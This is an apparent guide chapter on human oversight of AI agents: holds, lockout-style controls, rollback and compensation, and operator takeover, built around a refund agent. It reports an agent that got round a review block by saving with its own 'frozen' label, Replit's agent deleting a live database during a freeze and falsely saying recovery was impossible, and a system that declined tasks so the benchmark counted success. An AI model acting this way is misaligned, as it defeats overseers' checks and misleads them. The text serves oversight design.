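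Rejection is the better default for payments when a request expires, but it also causes problems. A customer who is owed 180 dollars isn't paid, and a colleague who sees "rejected" will assume that somebody looked at the case. The record should therefore distinguish "expired without a decision" from "rejected by" a named person. Rejection is the wrong default for protective actions, because a stolen card stays open if an agent asks permission to block it and nobody answers.

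In Zhang's scheme, an agent whose request is rejected loses 20% of the budget it had reserved for the action, which discourages it from testing its limits with repeated requests. It loses the same amount when the review time runs out, so an agent with slow reviewers uses up its budget even if all its requests are sensible.

The hold can also stay in force while the case moves to somebody else, as in the fraud hold above. This is usually the best choice for work that is hard to reverse, but it takes staff time. If nobody handles the escalated cases, old holds pile up until someone clears them in bulk, including any that mattered. A company could set two deadlines, so that the case moves to a second person after a day, and after a week the company closes it without paying the refund and tells the customer.

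### Who may release a hold

The agent should never be able to release its own holds. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a case in which an agent tried to finalise a manuscript and the software blocked it because a review was still open. The agent then saved the manuscript again with its own "frozen" label, and noted in the record that it did so because the proper tool had blocked it. The builders responded by removing that label from anything an agent saves. A refund agent could bypass a hold in the same way if the shop stores holds as a field in the order record, which the agent can edit. The shop should store them where the agent's credentials don't let it write.

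The person who placed a hold is often not the best person to release it. The operator noticed the odd card, but the analyst can tell whether it matters. The operator may also be under pressure to finish her queue. The credential hold is an exception, because the engineer who placed it also knows when the new key works.

Some holds can be lifted without a person. Software can send the two test requests for the payment key and lift the hold when both give the right result. It should still record which program lifted the hold and what it observed, and the hold needs a named person to handle it if the tests never succeed.

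### Locks and tags in factories

Factories have long had a similar problem. When a fitter reaches into a machine, a colleague who doesn't know that she is there might switch it on. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) addressed this danger in *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). The rule's official text, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, sets out a fixed sequence:

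1. The worker shuts the machine down and operates every device that separates it from its energy, such as a circuit breaker or a valve.
2. She fastens a lock to each of these devices. The lock shows who she is.
3. She releases or restrains any energy still stored in the machine, such as pressure in a pipe. If it could build up again, she has to keep checking.
4. Before she starts work, she verifies that the machine is isolated.

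When several people work on one machine, each can put their own lock on a shared hasp, and the machine can't start until every lock is removed. The rule about the empty set works the same way.

A tag is a label with words such as "Do Not Start", and it is weaker than a lock. Where a device can take a lock, the employer must use one unless it can show that tags give equal protection. OSHA requires training on the limits of tags, including that they "may evoke a false sense of security". A chat message asking the team to leave the refund alone is like a tag, while a hold that the gate checks before every payment is much closer to a lock. The rule doesn't count a push button as isolating a machine, because the button acts only on the control circuit. The same could be said of most pause buttons for agents.

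The worker who fastened a lock normally removes it. If she isn't available, the employer may have it removed under a documented procedure, which the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2018) summarises. The employer must verify that she is not on the premises, make all reasonable efforts to tell her the lock has been removed, and make sure she knows before she resumes work. A lock is not removed just because a set time has passed. A company could use the same three steps for a hold whose owner has gone home.

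The compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces a letter from 2000 whose writer found no ban on master keys in the rule. In software, a database administrator always has the equivalent of a master key, because they can delete any hold. Deleting a hold may leave no trace, unlike cutting a steel lock, so the company needs a log of releases that the administrator can't alter.

The comparison fails in other ways. A lock blocks a switch even if everyone forgets about it, while a hold works only where a program checks it. Unlike an agent, a machine stands in one place and has a limited number of energy sources. An operator can't remove a payment from a bank's queue the way a fitter can release the pressure in a pipe. Testing is also riskier, because trying out a real refund may pay it, whereas pressing "start" on an isolated machine does nothing.

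The people involved also have different incentives. The fitter has her own hands in the machine, so she has good reason to keep her lock on while she works and to remove it when she finishes. The person who places a fraud hold loses nothing if she forgets about it, and the customer waiting for 180 dollars can't see whose name is on it.

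## What rollback can and cannot undo

Suppose the fraud analyst clears both cards, but the warehouse reports that the customer never sent the goods back. The pause also came too late to stop the refund. The provider's list shows that the 180 dollars went out at 14:00:03. The customer has received an email about the refund, and the ledger records it as paid. The operator asks her colleagues to roll it all back.

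### Three operations under one name

An engineer, a database administrator and a bookkeeper could each follow that instruction and do something different:

| Operation | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | The agent's conversation and its position in the workflow | Every effect outside the agent |
| Restoring data or software | The shop's own records, or the version of the agent it runs | Other companies' systems, and people who have already acted on the data |
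| Compensation | The situation from now on, through a new action | The fact that the first effect happened |

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents can change course midway, points out that none of the three recovers the time and computing power the agent has spent.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers and that reversing external effects is rarer still. One reason is missing records. Suppose the shop discovers a false note in the agent's memory, such as "this customer's returns need no inspection". The shop can easily delete the note, but it can correct the resulting refunds only if the software recorded, when the agent acted, which refunds relied on the note.

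Rollback in Tallam's architecture combines two of the operations by returning the agent to a checkpoint and compensating for its actions since then, where compensations exist. He considers this the most demanding of his six interventions because every tool must provide a way to offset its own effects.

### An agent that has forgotten its own payment

After a crash, the latest checkpoint can be a few seconds out of date. If an engineer deliberately restores an older checkpoint, it can be hours out of date. Suppose she returns the refund agent to its state at 13:55. Its conversation then contains a refund request but no record of a payment, so it may well pay again. This time it might choose the card that paid for the order, which would be a better choice. But a key computed from the request's content would then differ from the first key, so the provider would treat the payment as new.

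*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites researchers who found five ways checkpoint and rollback functions fail across five frameworks. Their demonstrations included a double payment, unauthorised mail forwarding and a bypassed malware check. Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval or credential that the agent had already used up, which *ACRFence* calls "authority resurrection". *ACRFence* counters both problems with a log of irreversible effects. After a restore, its software either reuses the recorded result or treats the new attempt as a separate branch. This protects only effects that somebody has identified as irreversible.

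Old errors in a conversation can mislead the model, so developers have a reason to shorten an agent's history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) argues that removing errors from the history does harm when their effects remain in the environment. Its experiments used GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in two simulated environments that the researchers could restore exactly.

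*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that when software restores the environment but keeps the agent's notes, some notes become false, such as "the ledger is up to date". Its method discards statements about the abandoned attempt and keeps general lessons. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its working environment and passes on information from earlier attempts.

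Such methods suit environments that a researcher can reset. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) tests recovery in two puzzle games and two simulated worlds, and warns that restoring a state there should not be taken to mean that real consequences have been reversed. Before restarting a restored refund agent, the shop should use the effect record to give it a list of the effects still in place.

### Reversible, compensable, irreversible

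An effect is reversible if another action puts everything back exactly as it was. *Revisable by Design* writes this as

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

which means that doing *a* and then its inverse *a*⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing. An effect is compensable if a new action can offset it but leaves traces, and irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. In the shop:

- A "refund in progress" label on an order is reversible, provided that nobody has acted on it.
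- The refund is compensable. The shop may get the 180 dollars back, but the customer's bank statement will show both payments.
- An e-mail that discloses one customer's address to another is irreversible. The shop can ask the recipient to delete it, but she has already read it.

Whether an action is reversible can change with time. If a storage service keeps deleted files for thirty days, a deletion is reversible on the first day and irreversible on the thirty-first. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore proposes a standard declaration for tools that covers the inverse action, who has the authority to restore, what compensation costs and how long the option remains available. It treats disclosure separately. Making a public file private again restores the file's settings, but someone may have copied it while it was public.

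Developers have to assign these classes before the agent runs, while they can still require approval for irreversible actions. After an incident, the operator mainly uses the classes to decide what to handle first, for example stopping a deletion that becomes permanent at midnight before correcting a wrong ledger entry.

### Compensation in reverse order

The usual method of compensation comes from databases. A database normally treats a transaction as a single unit. It locks the records involved until the transaction is complete, so it can erase a partial attempt before anyone else sees it. This works badly for transactions that last hours. If a booking session waits for the customer after every flight, the locks prevent everyone else from booking those flights.

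Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a transaction into short ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect at once. Each has a compensating transaction *C* that undoes it "from a semantic point of view", without necessarily restoring the earlier state of the database. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, if everything succeeds
- *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁, if the work stops after step *j*

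Compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If someone cancels a flight before cancelling its insurance, the insurer may no longer recognise the booking number.

For the refund, the steps and compensations look like this. A fourth step, closing the case, never ran.

| Step | What the agent did | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid 180 dollars to the customer | Reclaim the money through the payment provider |
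| 2 | E-mailed her that the money was on its way | Send a correction |
| 3 | Entered the refund in the ledger | Add an entry that cancels it |

The bookkeeper first cancels the ledger entry, and a colleague emails the customer that the shop has taken back the refund. Then the payment provider refuses to reclaim the money because the customer has closed that card account.

### When a compensation fails

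The shop is now worse informed than before. The ledger shows no outstanding refund although the 180 dollars are gone, and the customer has a second false e-mail. The first two compensating actions would have been correct only if the last one had succeeded. The bookkeeper has to add another entry for the 180 dollars the customer owes, and somebody has to write to her again to ask for payment.

The shop could have avoided this by trying the doubtful compensation first and writing the e-mail and the ledger entry once it knew the result, since the three compensations don't depend on each other technically. Reverse order is a safe default when nobody knows the dependencies, but an operator who knows them can begin with the compensation most likely to fail.

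*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes a compensation as a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. After a stop, if the operator has revoked the agent's payment key, the agent can't reclaim the money, and a person has to do it with their own login. That is usually preferable, but it means automatic rollback may stop working as soon as the agent's access is revoked.

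*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) catalogues further failures, including these:

- **Compensation under an unknown outcome.** If the provider had never paid the refund, reclaiming it would take 180 dollars from a customer who had received nothing.
- **Uncompensated residue.** An effect survives because no compensation exists, nobody ran it, or it was incomplete.
- **Phantom compensation.** The compensation works, but a consequence outside the system survives. The customer may have read that her money was coming and ordered a replacement from another shop. No entry in the first shop's software will cancel that order.

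### Records that other people have changed

Because each step of a saga takes effect immediately, other people can act on its result before anyone compensates for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a flight with 40 reservations. An agent adds one, making 41, and then two other customers book, making 43. If the compensation restores the old number, 40, it wipes out two valid bookings. It has to subtract one instead, leaving 42.

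Subtracting the agent's change works for quantities, but not for values such as a delivery address. If the agent changed an address and a colleague has since corrected it, writing back the old address would erase the correction. A sensible rule is to restore an old value only if the record still contains exactly what the agent wrote, and otherwise to ask a person.

Even a correct compensation can leave others with outdated information. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, the system does not notify transactions that read a result before it was compensated for. If the shop's weekly report already counts the 180 dollars as a refund, the report stays wrong until somebody reruns it.

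Restoring a whole database carries the largest risk of this kind. Returning the shop's database to 13:55 would remove the agent's ledger entry and every order customers have placed since. If the same database stores the holds, the restore would also delete the fraud hold from 14:00 and the credential hold from 14:20. It could delete the effect record and reinstate revoked permissions. The administrator can avoid most of this by restoring the old version to a separate copy and transferring only the damaged records. Holds, revocations and the effect record should be stored somewhere the restore doesn't touch.

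### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Returning software to an earlier version can do harm even when engineers do it correctly. The best-documented example involves automated trading rather than an AI agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described it in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings the company neither admitted nor denied.

Knight, a stockbroker, used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router's servers still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once an order was filled, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't retest the function.

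In July 2012 Knight installed new code that gave a new meaning to the flag that had formerly activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one checked his work. On the morning of 1 August, this happened:

1. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't generally review such messages, and no one acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
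2. Orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer received the count.
3. Staff searched for the cause while the system went on trading.
4. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it.
5. New orders still carried the flag, so they activated Power Peg on those servers too.

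In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to roughly 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars. The SEC found that removing the code worsened the problem, but gave no figure for the additional loss. Knight later agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

Going back to the last version failed here because the new orders still came in, and the old code gave a different meaning to a flag they used. The fault was in the old code. Rolling back is still a reasonable reflex when trouble starts on the day of a change. Something similar could happen to the shop. Suppose the status code "R" used to mean "ready to refund" but has meant "under review" since last week. If an engineer reinstated last month's version of the agent, it would pay every refund still under review.

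The SEC also criticised Knight for lacking clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If staff had disconnected the router first, removing the code from the seven servers could have done no further damage. Even a perfect software rollback would not have undone Knight's mistaken trades, which included unwanted purchases worth about 3.5 billion dollars. Knight could only compensate for them by making new trades at market prices.

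### The database that Replit's agent declared lost

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent such changes.

Lemkin then asked about recovery. According to his post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the agent replied that rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, still describes the data loss as permanent.

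An agent's statement about what can be undone is text from a model that may not have checked the backup system. The operator should look at that system herself or ask the vendor. If the agent wrongly says that recovery is impossible and she believes it, she may start rebuilding by hand and overwrite the versions she needs. Wrongly saying that a deletion can be undone is at least as dangerous, because it encourages people to approve the deletion. One case doesn't show how often agents get this wrong, or why this one did. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is no better as evidence than its claim about the backup.

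Replit's rollback function also covers database changes and the "AI conversation context", according to a description quoted by The Stack. An operator who uses it may therefore lose the conversation in which the agent made the mistake, and should copy it first. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development from live databases and to improve rollback.

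### Undo systems for language-model agents

Researchers have tried to build compensation into agents so that it doesn't depend on the model's memory. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) pairs each operation with a compensation and keeps a graph of which operations depend on which. When something fails, the software uses the graph to work out what to compensate for and in what order. Separate agents, each with a short context, check for broken constraints.

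In March 2025, researchers tested SagaLLM on four planning problems from the REALM-Bench benchmark, alongside four language models working alone. In one problem, a family must have dinner ready by six even though one member's flight is three hours late. Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that left the oven unattended and allowed half an hour for a one-hour drive. SagaLLM stored everyone's position and constraints outside the conversation, returned to the last saved state, cancelled the affected parts of the schedule and planned again. The problem is a fair test of whether a system keeps track of constraints, but it is an easy test of rollback, because cancelling a schedule entry always works, whereas trying to recover a refund that has already been paid can fail.

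*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles most of the recovery without the model. The software logs every tool call. After an error, it retries, then looks for an alternative tool. If both fail, it goes through the log backwards and compensates for each completed call. It can still use a model to determine which tool reverses which, though developers can specify the pairs themselves.

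They compared RAC with an ordinary LangGraph agent, the same agent with written instructions on recovery, and SagaLLM. Three of the problems involved failures that the task description didn't mention, and each system had three attempts at each:

| Problem | LangGraph | LangGraph with instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
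| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the first two must be cancelled | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem is the closest to a real rollback. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the Gemini 2.5 Flash they had used earlier, all four systems failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but they don't support the hope that a better model alone will solve the problem. The comparison with SagaLLM needs even more caution, because the published code didn't run and Perera and colleagues rebuilt parts of it. In one extra test without cost limits, their version replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations.

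The results on customer-service tasks show why "success" needs a definition. On the telephone-support tasks, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of runs but completed the task in only 2%. In nearly all the others, it declined the task and left no side effects, which the benchmark also counts as success. RAC succeeded in 99% of runs and completed the task in 99%. Declining may be acceptable to an operator who wants a clean state after a stop, but it leaves the customer's problem unsolved.

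Two features of RAC would worry a shop. If the software finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so it would skip a sent e-mail without reporting it. In the published algorithm, the rollback also stops and reports an error as soon as a compensation fails. If a locked ledger blocked the first compensation in the refund case, the software wouldn't go on to reclaim the money.

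STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a system that repairs cloud services and can undo its repairs. According to the summary in *POLAR* (2026), it divides a repair into limited transactions, saves a checkpoint for each, and keeps a stack of the actions it has taken. It rates the severity of the fault with a single number, which determines whether a transaction stands. If the transaction doesn't stand, an undo agent reverses the actions. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, lists this kind of rollback among the practices for building reliable agents.

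A rule like this might have caught Knight's mistake within minutes if the severity number had included the volume of orders leaving the router. It would have reinstated the new code on the seven servers, but it would not have reversed any trades. The approach suits cloud systems because so much there can be undone by restarting a server or restoring a setting. A single number can also leave out damage that nobody thought to include, such as deleted logs.

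An undo log is of little use if the software can't check what happened in other systems. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on twelve business workflows in paired runs, one without a fault and one with a lost confirmation. Only 47% of the runs that succeeded without the fault also succeeded with it. Simple retries duplicated an effect in 53% of trials. A recovery program that kept its own journal, but couldn't query the remote service and had no list of inverse actions, did so in 52%. The paper lists faults during compensation as a category but doesn't test them.

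Most of this evidence comes from simulations. The same cloud review found only one study of agent applications in production, not counting agents that operate clouds. It is still unknown how often automatic compensation works on real payment systems, with cancellation deadlines and closed accounts.

### After "rollback complete"

A message that a rollback is complete shows that the software carried out the reversing steps on its list and received no error that it recognised. The list may lack a tool for which nobody defined a compensation. A provider may have accepted a request to reclaim money without having moved any. What the operator still has to check depends on the operation:

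- **After restoring a checkpoint**, she needs the effects since that checkpoint and the approvals that the agent had already used.
- **After restoring data**, she needs to know which valid changes have disappeared, and whether the holds and revocations are still in force.
- **After restoring software**, an engineer should test the old version with today's inputs before it handles real cases.
- **After a compensation**, she has to look for its result in the outside system and ask who may have acted on the original effect.

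She should also ask what has changed since the agent made the mistake. If the order record still lists the goods as returned, even a perfectly restored agent will read it and pay the 180 dollars again. Somebody has to correct that record before anyone releases the run.

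## Whether the operator can take over

Somebody still has to correct the order record, decide about the 180 dollars and answer the customer. The shop has assigned this to the operator on the afternoon rota, whose job description allows her to pay, refuse or reclaim a refund. But she may have supervised the agent for a year without handling a refund herself, and her login to the payment system may have expired.

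Her authority is of little use to her unless she also has:

- an understanding of this particular case
- access to the systems the agent was using, with the right to change things in them
- the skill to do the work by hand, and enough time
- the knowledge that she is now in charge, which her colleagues must share.

Access is the easiest of these to check. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interrupting an agent from taking over, where the user assumes control of the environment in which the agent was working. If an agent operates a web browser, the operator can take over in the browser itself. But the refund agent calls the payment provider's software directly, so it leaves no half-filled form for her to finish. Even with her own login to the provider's website, she may find the refund listed there under a number she has never seen.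 To check her access, she could open a recent refund there once a month and go through every step except the last click.

### What Bainbridge saw in control rooms

Industry has struggled with the other requirements for decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discusses research on process plants and cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. Something is usually wrong at that moment, so the operator needs more skill than average, but has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand.

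Manual skills fade without use. A formerly experienced operator may overcorrect, and then she can't tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or her own misjudgement. Her knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. The shop may have the same problem. A clerk who handled refunds before the shop began using the agent knows what to do when a customer has closed her card account, but a clerk hired since may never have seen this happen.

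An operator also needs time to understand the current situation. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over immediately can act only on minimal information.

Asking the operator to watch the automation all day doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Keeping a log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

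The paper is a discussion, not an experiment, and it doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. Its points about knowledge and understanding the current situation apply more directly to office work than its points about manual skill, since a task like issuing a refund doesn't require fine hand movements.

The shop's operator has more time to take over than a pilot does. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and inexpensive, and an unpaid refund can usually wait an hour. The operator can spend twenty minutes reading before she decides anything, provided that nothing else in the case is getting worse.

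### Losing track of the situation

Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" to mean perceiving the relevant facts and understanding what they mean. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects it by giving people a navigation task that an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules, had partly or fully taken over. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control people had kept while working with the system was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

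This suggests leaving some decisions to people during normal operation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored such intermediate arrangements in another control task. At the shop, the agent could gather the documents and the operator could choose the card and the amount. That would keep her familiar with refunds but lose much of the speed the shop bought the agent for, so this arrangement makes more sense for a sample of cases or for large amounts.

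*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same research to people who oversee AI agents. It argues that when a system rarely needs intervention, its users become less able to intervene, but they must still be alert enough to do so at the right moment.

### Seconds at the wheel

Takeover has been measured most in driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from when the car asked the driver to take over, or something critical happened on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

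They compared conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies, and combined both approaches in a statistical model. The comparisons within studies gave these average differences:

| Comparison | Difference in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Driver has a lot of time rather than little | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Driver is holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
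| Driver takes over for the second time rather than the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Car gives an audible request rather than only a visual one | 1.41 seconds shorter, based on five or fewer studies |

Drivers who have more time use it, for instance to check their mirrors, so Zhang and colleagues don't think a low average response time should necessarily be a design goal. Their analysis measures how fast drivers responded, not how well, and some of the fast responses in the underlying studies were hazardous. Nearly all the studies used simulators. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, which makes the results look better than they should.

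Take-over times for drivers don't apply to office work. A driver can see the road, has the pedals in front of her and probably drove a car by hand last week. The refund operator has to work out what happened at a payment provider, on a mail server and in her own company. A company measuring take-over time should therefore measure until her first well-founded decision, not just until she opens the case file.

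Some of the other findings are plausible in an office too. Practice probably helps, and an audible alert is harder to miss than a label that changes colour. The treatment of missing responses also matters, because a company that averages only the alerts somebody answered leaves out the one that nobody opened all night.

### People who pick up an agent's work

Recent research on language-model agents covers parts of this problem, mostly by studying programmers. Understanding somebody else's program was already slow before AI. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) cites earlier estimates that developers spend 52% to 70% of their time understanding existing code before they change it.

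Reviewing an agent's work does not seem to give people the understanding that comes from doing it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who used a coding agent to build a small browser game with people who used a chatbot. Agent users who reviewed the changes file by file understood the program better than those who accepted everything automatically, but still fell short of the chatbot users' average. The agent users chose how carefully to review, so the careful ones may have been better programmers to begin with. Agent users also understood their programs better when the programs were shorter and had fewer comments.

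*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment with 35 participants. Developers generally reported understanding generated code less well than code they had written themselves. Two said they come to understand code by writing and revising it. One found a stranger's handwritten code easier to follow than code they had generated with an LLM. The participants' ratings of their own understanding agreed with the researchers' measurements. If that also holds for operators handling refunds, a supervisor should take an operator seriously when she says she doesn't understand a case.

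An operator who watches an agent live may still not know why it chose the wrong card. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions. Thirteen said they had to infer the agent's intentions because the display showed what it was doing but not why.

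The operator may also feel more in control than she is. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 37 participants rated their control over recovery with two interfaces, a conventional chat and TaskVM, a system that manages the state of the agent's task. TaskVM scored 5.56 out of 7 and the chat 4.63. But participants watched the same recorded run both times, and the paper cautions that the ratings measure perceived control. They don't show that anyone could have rescued a failing task.

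None of these experiments had a person finish a half-completed business case with money at stake. Research on interrupted work often has another model continue it instead. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), for example, gives different models the same history and stopping point and compares how well they continue. A model can read a long log in seconds, so these results are little help in estimating how long a person would need.

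### Two ways of handing over

When two pilots share the controls of an aircraft, both may try to fly it, or each may believe that the other is flying. Pilots prevent this with a fixed spoken exchange:

1. The pilot who is flying says, "You have the flight controls."
2. The other pilot takes them and answers, "I have the flight controls."
3. The first pilot lets go, confirms with "You have the flight controls", and checks that the other is really flying.

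The first pilot stays responsible until the second has answered. Many office handovers stop after the request. For example, an operator writes "can you take the refund?" in a chat and goes home, and her colleague reads it the next morning. The reviewer in OpenAI's September run was unsure whether the run should have been stopped at all. An explicit exchange would at least have established whose decision that was.

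The pilots' exchange establishes who is in charge but conveys little about the situation, since both pilots can see the same instruments. Hospital doctors need to convey much more when they change shifts. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested a method called I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Its five parts are illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats back the main points.

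At each hospital, the researchers counted errors for six months, introduced the method over the next six, and counted again for six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
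| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that better care could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the reviewers had become more lenient. The spoken handover took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

Because every hospital adopted I-PASS, the study can't prove that it caused the improvement. Other changes during those eighteen months could have contributed. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though that may be chance. Medication errors barely changed overall. The programme also included a two-hour workshop, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a poster campaign. Starmer and colleagues can't tell which parts mattered most, so a company that copies the five headings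 without the training shouldn't expect a 23% improvement.

Once the operator has cut off its access to the model, the refund agent can't answer questions the way a doctor going off shift can about a patient they have examined. The operator should therefore write the handover note herself, taking the facts from the effect record and the outside systems and adding her own judgement.

### A note for the refund

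The five parts of I-PASS translate fairly directly to a handover from a paused agent. Severity becomes a statement of what will get worse and when. The summary lists each effect as done, not done or unknown, with the time of the last check. The action list names a person and a deadline for each step. Situation awareness covers anything that can still act or change, including open holds, and the contingency plans tell the receiver what to do if that happens. The receiver's synthesis becomes the acceptance of charge.

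The note should probably also give the agent's reason for the disputed action, because people who watched agents at work often couldn't tell why the agents did things. If nobody has confirmed the reason, it should be marked as unchecked. The note should probably also state that the receiver's logins work. The rest should be short, with a link to the full records.

Suppose the operator at the shop, Helen Marsh, paused the refund at 14:00 and hands it over to Tom Birch before her shift ends. The payment request got lost, but a sub-agent still sent the e-mail, and both the fraud hold and the credential hold are in force:

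| Heading | Entry at 14:40 |
|---|---|
| Urgency | No money at risk while the holds are in force. The customer expects 180 dollars by tomorrow evening. |
| Payment | **Not paid.** The agent sent the request at 14:00:02 and got no reply. Marsh checked the provider's list at 14:15. A request from 14:00 would have appeared by 14:12. |
| E-mail | **Sent** at 14:00:03. The customer believes that the money is on its way. |
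| Ledger | **No entry.** Marsh checked at 14:16. |
| Agent's reason | It wrote that the customer had asked for a different card. Unchecked. Marsh found no such request in the customer's messages. |
| What can still act | Marsh stopped the run and its sub-agent and found no timers. The old payment key still works. |
| Holds | Fraud and payment key, both open. Releasing one does not free the refund. Conditions and contacts are in the hold list. |
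| Next steps | Birch tells the customer about the delay by 17:00 today. After the analyst's answer, he decides whether to pay and to which card. He pays only when both holds are gone. |
| If something changes | If the payment appears after all, phone the provider, ask whether it can still block it, and tell the analyst. If the customer calls, don't discuss card details. |
| Don't | Press "resume" or start a new run for this order. |
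| In charge | Marsh, until Birch accepts. His logins for the payment, e-mail and ledger systems worked at 14:35. |
| Accepted | Birch, 14:44: "Not paid, but she thinks it is. Two holds. I write to her by five." |

The last line is more useful than a ticked box because it shows Marsh what Birch understood. If Birch had written "refund paid, ledger still open", Marsh would have noticed the misunderstanding while she was still at her desk. If he hadn't replied, she would still be in charge and would have to find somebody else.

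Software can fill in most of the times and effects, but a note that looks complete can still leave out what the receiver needs. *Handoff Debt* (2026) offers a way to test for such gaps. It defines handoff debt as the extra effort a successor needs because the handover information was insufficient. Its experiments keep the interrupted programming task, the stopping point and the successor model the same, and vary only that information. The shop could run a similar test on a training system by giving two groups of clerks the same paused case, one with the note and one with only the raw log, and comparing how long they take to work out whether the customer has her money. It should also count wrong answers, because a misleading note could lead clerks to the wrong answer faster.

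### Ninety more cases every hour

One careful handover doesn't help much if hundreds of cases are waiting. Take a hypothetical shop that receives 120 refund cases an hour, all of which the agent used to clear. After a pause, three people take over, and each clears ten an hour. The backlog then grows by

120 − (3 × 10) = 90 cases an hour.

The shop would need twelve people to keep up while the agent is paused, but it has three. After four hours, 360 cases are waiting. If the agent then returns at its old speed, it only keeps pace with new cases, and the three people need another twelve hours to clear the old ones.

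The first hours are likely to be worse, because interrupted cases take longer than new ones. Suppose forty cases were in progress when the agent was paused, and each takes twelve minutes instead of six because somebody has to check what the agent had already done. Three people need 160 minutes to finish them, and 320 new cases arrive in the meantime.

A growing backlog also pressures the operator to restart the agent before anyone has found the fault. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time but are less effective under time pressure. The company should therefore plan how to relieve that pressure before it has to pause an agent.

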